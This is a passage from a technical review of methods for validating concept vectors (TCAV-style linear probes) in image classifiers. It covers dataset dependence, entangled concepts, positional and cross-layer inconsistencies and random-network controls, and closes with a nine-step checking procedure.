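However, two probes can detect the same thing even if their vectors have low similarity. If two channels almost always rise and fall together, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give nearly the same scores, although the vectors are at right angles. Small differences between the datasets could then change the weights a lot without changing the predictions much. Sampling noise could change the weights further. Comparing vectors fitted to separate halves of one dataset would show by how much, but the paper doesn't do this. Testing the ADE20k probes on Pascal images would show whether the difference in weights affects detection.

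The choice of dataset also changed other kinds of explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 of the network's channels with each dataset, and about half of them received very different labels. One channel was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. A third method predicts the network's output directly from the concept labels. It explained "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

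They recommend a concept dataset that resembles the network's training data, and suggest a way to check the resemblance. They kept the network's features and retrained its final layer on each concept dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. An explanation built from a few labelled concepts is unlikely to do better than a layer with access to all the features, so these figures are a rough upper limit for such explanations.

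Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median average precision, corrected for how common each label is, was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. When they decomposed ten scene classes with the method of Zhou and colleagues, every explanation included at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene. For "bathroom", this was true of all five main concepts, including "toilet" and "bathtub".

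They take this as a reason to doubt that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. The comparison somewhat favours the scene classifier, which had more training examples and could adjust its features, while the concept probes were trained on a frozen network. The result is still a good reason not to trust a vector whose probe performs badly.

### Entangled concepts

If two concepts usually appear together, the vector for one may also respond to the other. *Explaining Explainability* calls this entanglement and tests it with Elements, a synthetic dataset in which the researchers control the colour, shape and texture of every object. They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all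 triangles were red and nothing else was.

The "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept. Different example images could fix this only if they included objects the network had never seen, such as red squares.

Entanglement also affected the explanations. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, and in the first network only those two concepts had high TCAV scores. In the second network, "red" also had a high score. The researchers call this misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it was unlikely to be using colour.

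That argument isn't conclusive, because every red object in the second version is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any errors. Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, though it may still use it. Images of red striped squares would show whether it does, because a network that uses red should raise its score for "striped triangles" on those images.

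Vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as "red", "green" and "blue", had negative similarities. The paper attributes this to the network, which has learned that an object has only one colour. But the choice of example images could produce the same result. The positives for "red" contain only red objects, while the negatives contain a random mixture. If the network encodes the three colours in perpendicular directions r, g and b, the mean difference for "red" is

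r − (r + g + b)/3 = (2r − g − b)/3

Its cosine with the matching vector for "blue" is −0.5. With six colours instead of three, the cosine would be −0.2. This agrees with the paper's finding that negative similarities were weaker in the version of Elements with more colours.

Results on photographs are less clear. In a ResNet-50, the concepts closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path, so the "hedge" vector may partly represent paths.

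The researchers found a more serious case in a ResNet-50 that they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. When the negatives were images without vascular structures, the vector closest to "regular vascular structures" was "irregular vascular structures". Both probes could succeed by detecting vascular structures of any kind. With random images as negatives, this similarity disappeared, but the medical probes were only 50–65% accurate. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores.

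### Dependence on position

To detect the dependence on position that flattening allows, *Explaining Explainability* puts the flattened vector back into the shape of the grid and calculates the length of the weights at each position:

spatial norm at a position = √(sum over channels of weight²)

If the weights at one position are (3, 4) and those at another are (0, 1), the norms are 5 and 1, so the first position can affect the score far more. The norm doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

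When the researchers placed red objects only on the left of the example images, the norms were high on the left. When the concept could appear anywhere in the images, the norms were roughly even after averaging over 30 vectors fitted with different negatives. But each vector had its own uneven pattern, so a user who fits only one may get a vector that weights some positions more heavily by chance.

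Position can also be part of what the network has learned. The researchers trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV scores were high for "stripes on the left" but often not significant for "stripes on the right". This dependence on position is useful because it shows that the network treats the same pattern differently in different places.

In the melanoma network, the vectors for medical signs had their largest weights at the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. The vector for "dark borders" had its largest weights only at the top, although a border can be on any side. Randomly flipping the example images made the probe more accurate but hardly changed the norms. An averaged probe would largely avoid this problem but is poorly suited to concepts defined by their location, such as "dark corners".

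### Disagreement between layers

A user who fits "striped" in two layers might expect both vectors to represent the same concept. *Explaining Explainability* defines consistency between layers as follows. If f is the part of the network that turns the activations a of the first layer into those of the second, the vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every image. The paper proves that this is possible only if f is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step of v₁. A ReLU shows why ordinary networks fail. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves it at zero. No single v₂ can match both changes.

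This definition is so strict that failing it is only weak evidence of misalignment. The measured mismatch is more informative. In a ResNet-50, the mismatch between "striped" vectors from neighbouring layers was smaller than for random vectors, but larger than the lowest value the researchers could reach by optimising v₂. The vectors therefore have related but different effects.

TCAV scores for the same concept and class can even conflict between layers. In one network trained on Elements, "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the probes were more than 93% accurate in both. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to matter for "tiger" and "leopard" only in the last layer tested, although probe accuracy was above 96% in every layer tested.

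To measure how common this is, the researchers counted how many layers gave a score above the average for random vectors:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

The score is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if a quarter of them disagree with the rest, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 combinations of concept and class in the ResNet-50. About 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. A user who tests one layer will therefore usually get the answer that most layers give, but not reliably enough for a medical application.

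Probes at different layers may disagree because the layers represent different aspects of the concept, as the researchers suggest, or because the probes' weights deviate from the encoding direction by different amounts. The vectors' alignment with the concept may also vary between layers, since *Probing the Probes* found several late layers in which the "dog" vector did not particularly favour dog breeds. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy doesn't rule out any of these problems.

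### What visual checks can reveal

The 2018 papers relied mainly on looking at images to check whether a probe had learned the intended concept. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs by their similarity to a concept vector and synthesised images whose activations lie far along it. Fong and Vedaldi showed examples from every decile of the scores instead of only the highest.

Sorting images by their score on a concept vector is easy, but the result depends on which images are sorted. *Probing the Probes* ranked test images that all contained a car. The top images for the classifier vector were street scenes with roads and buildings, while those for the segmentation vector were close-ups of shiny bodywork. The probes differed, but because every image shows a car, a viewer who expects a vector to represent "car" will easily believe that it does. Ranking images without cars is a harder test, because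 every top image is then a false positive.

Showing images from every decile of scores also helps reveal whether the vector depends on a correlated feature. If a "horse" vector depends on grass, the top decile contains horses in fields, so the vector appears to have learned the concept. The lower deciles reveal the error because horses in stables score below empty meadows. This check, too, works only if the collection includes horses without grass and grass without horses.

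Synthesised images can isolate a cue that always appears alongside the object in photographs, because they aren't limited to the photographs in a collection. In *Probing the Probes*, the images synthesised for the classifier vectors showed more water around boats and more grass around horses than those for the segmentation vectors. *Explaining Explainability* compared synthesised images across layers and found box-like shapes for "car" in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones.

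Synthesised images are hard to interpret. *Probing the Probes* cites a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which they offered little advantage over natural images, and a 2023 study by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks processed the two kinds differently. Visual checks are good for suggesting what a vector might have picked up, but confirming it requires a test with changed images.

### Controls with untrained networks

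A probe can also succeed because the concept is easy to detect in almost any set of image features. Alain and Bengio showed with handwritten digits that even random features can help a linear probe. A concept vector can be checked for this by fitting the same probe to the same images, using the same network with random weights, and comparing the accuracy. If a probe for "sky" reaches 90% accuracy with trained weights and 85% with random ones, most of its accuracy doesn't depend on what the network learned.

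*Probing the Probes*, *Explaining Explainability* and the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues all omit this control, so their results don't show how much of each probe's accuracy depends on the network's training. The control wouldn't replace the tests of alignment, because a network can learn to recognise horses while the probe still detects the grass around them.

### A procedure for checking a concept vector

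The following checks go roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

1. Fit the vector again on a separate set of positives and negatives from the same source. If the scores on new images change a lot, the vector depends on chance features of the examples.
2. Fit the same probe to the network with random weights. Similar accuracy means that the probe's success is not evidence of learning.
3. Look at the highest-scoring images without the concept. If they have the same surroundings or similar objects, the vector is responding to companions or is too broad.
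4. Compare the vector with those for related and opposite concepts, fitted with separate negatives. A high similarity is a warning of entanglement.
5. Plot the spatial norms of a flattened vector, and test the probe on flipped images. Uneven norms or a fall in accuracy can reveal an unwanted dependence on position.
6. Compare the localisation maps with the object's masks. Strong positive values far from the object suggest a background cue.
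7. Test the probe on images that separate the concept from its usual companions, such as horses indoors and empty pastures. Low accuracy on either group exposes a spurious correlation that ordinary test images miss.
8. Test the probe on a second concept dataset. A large fall in accuracy means that the vector is specific to the first collection.
9. Repeat the explanation in several layers. If the sign of the effect changes, a result from one layer can't stand for the whole network.
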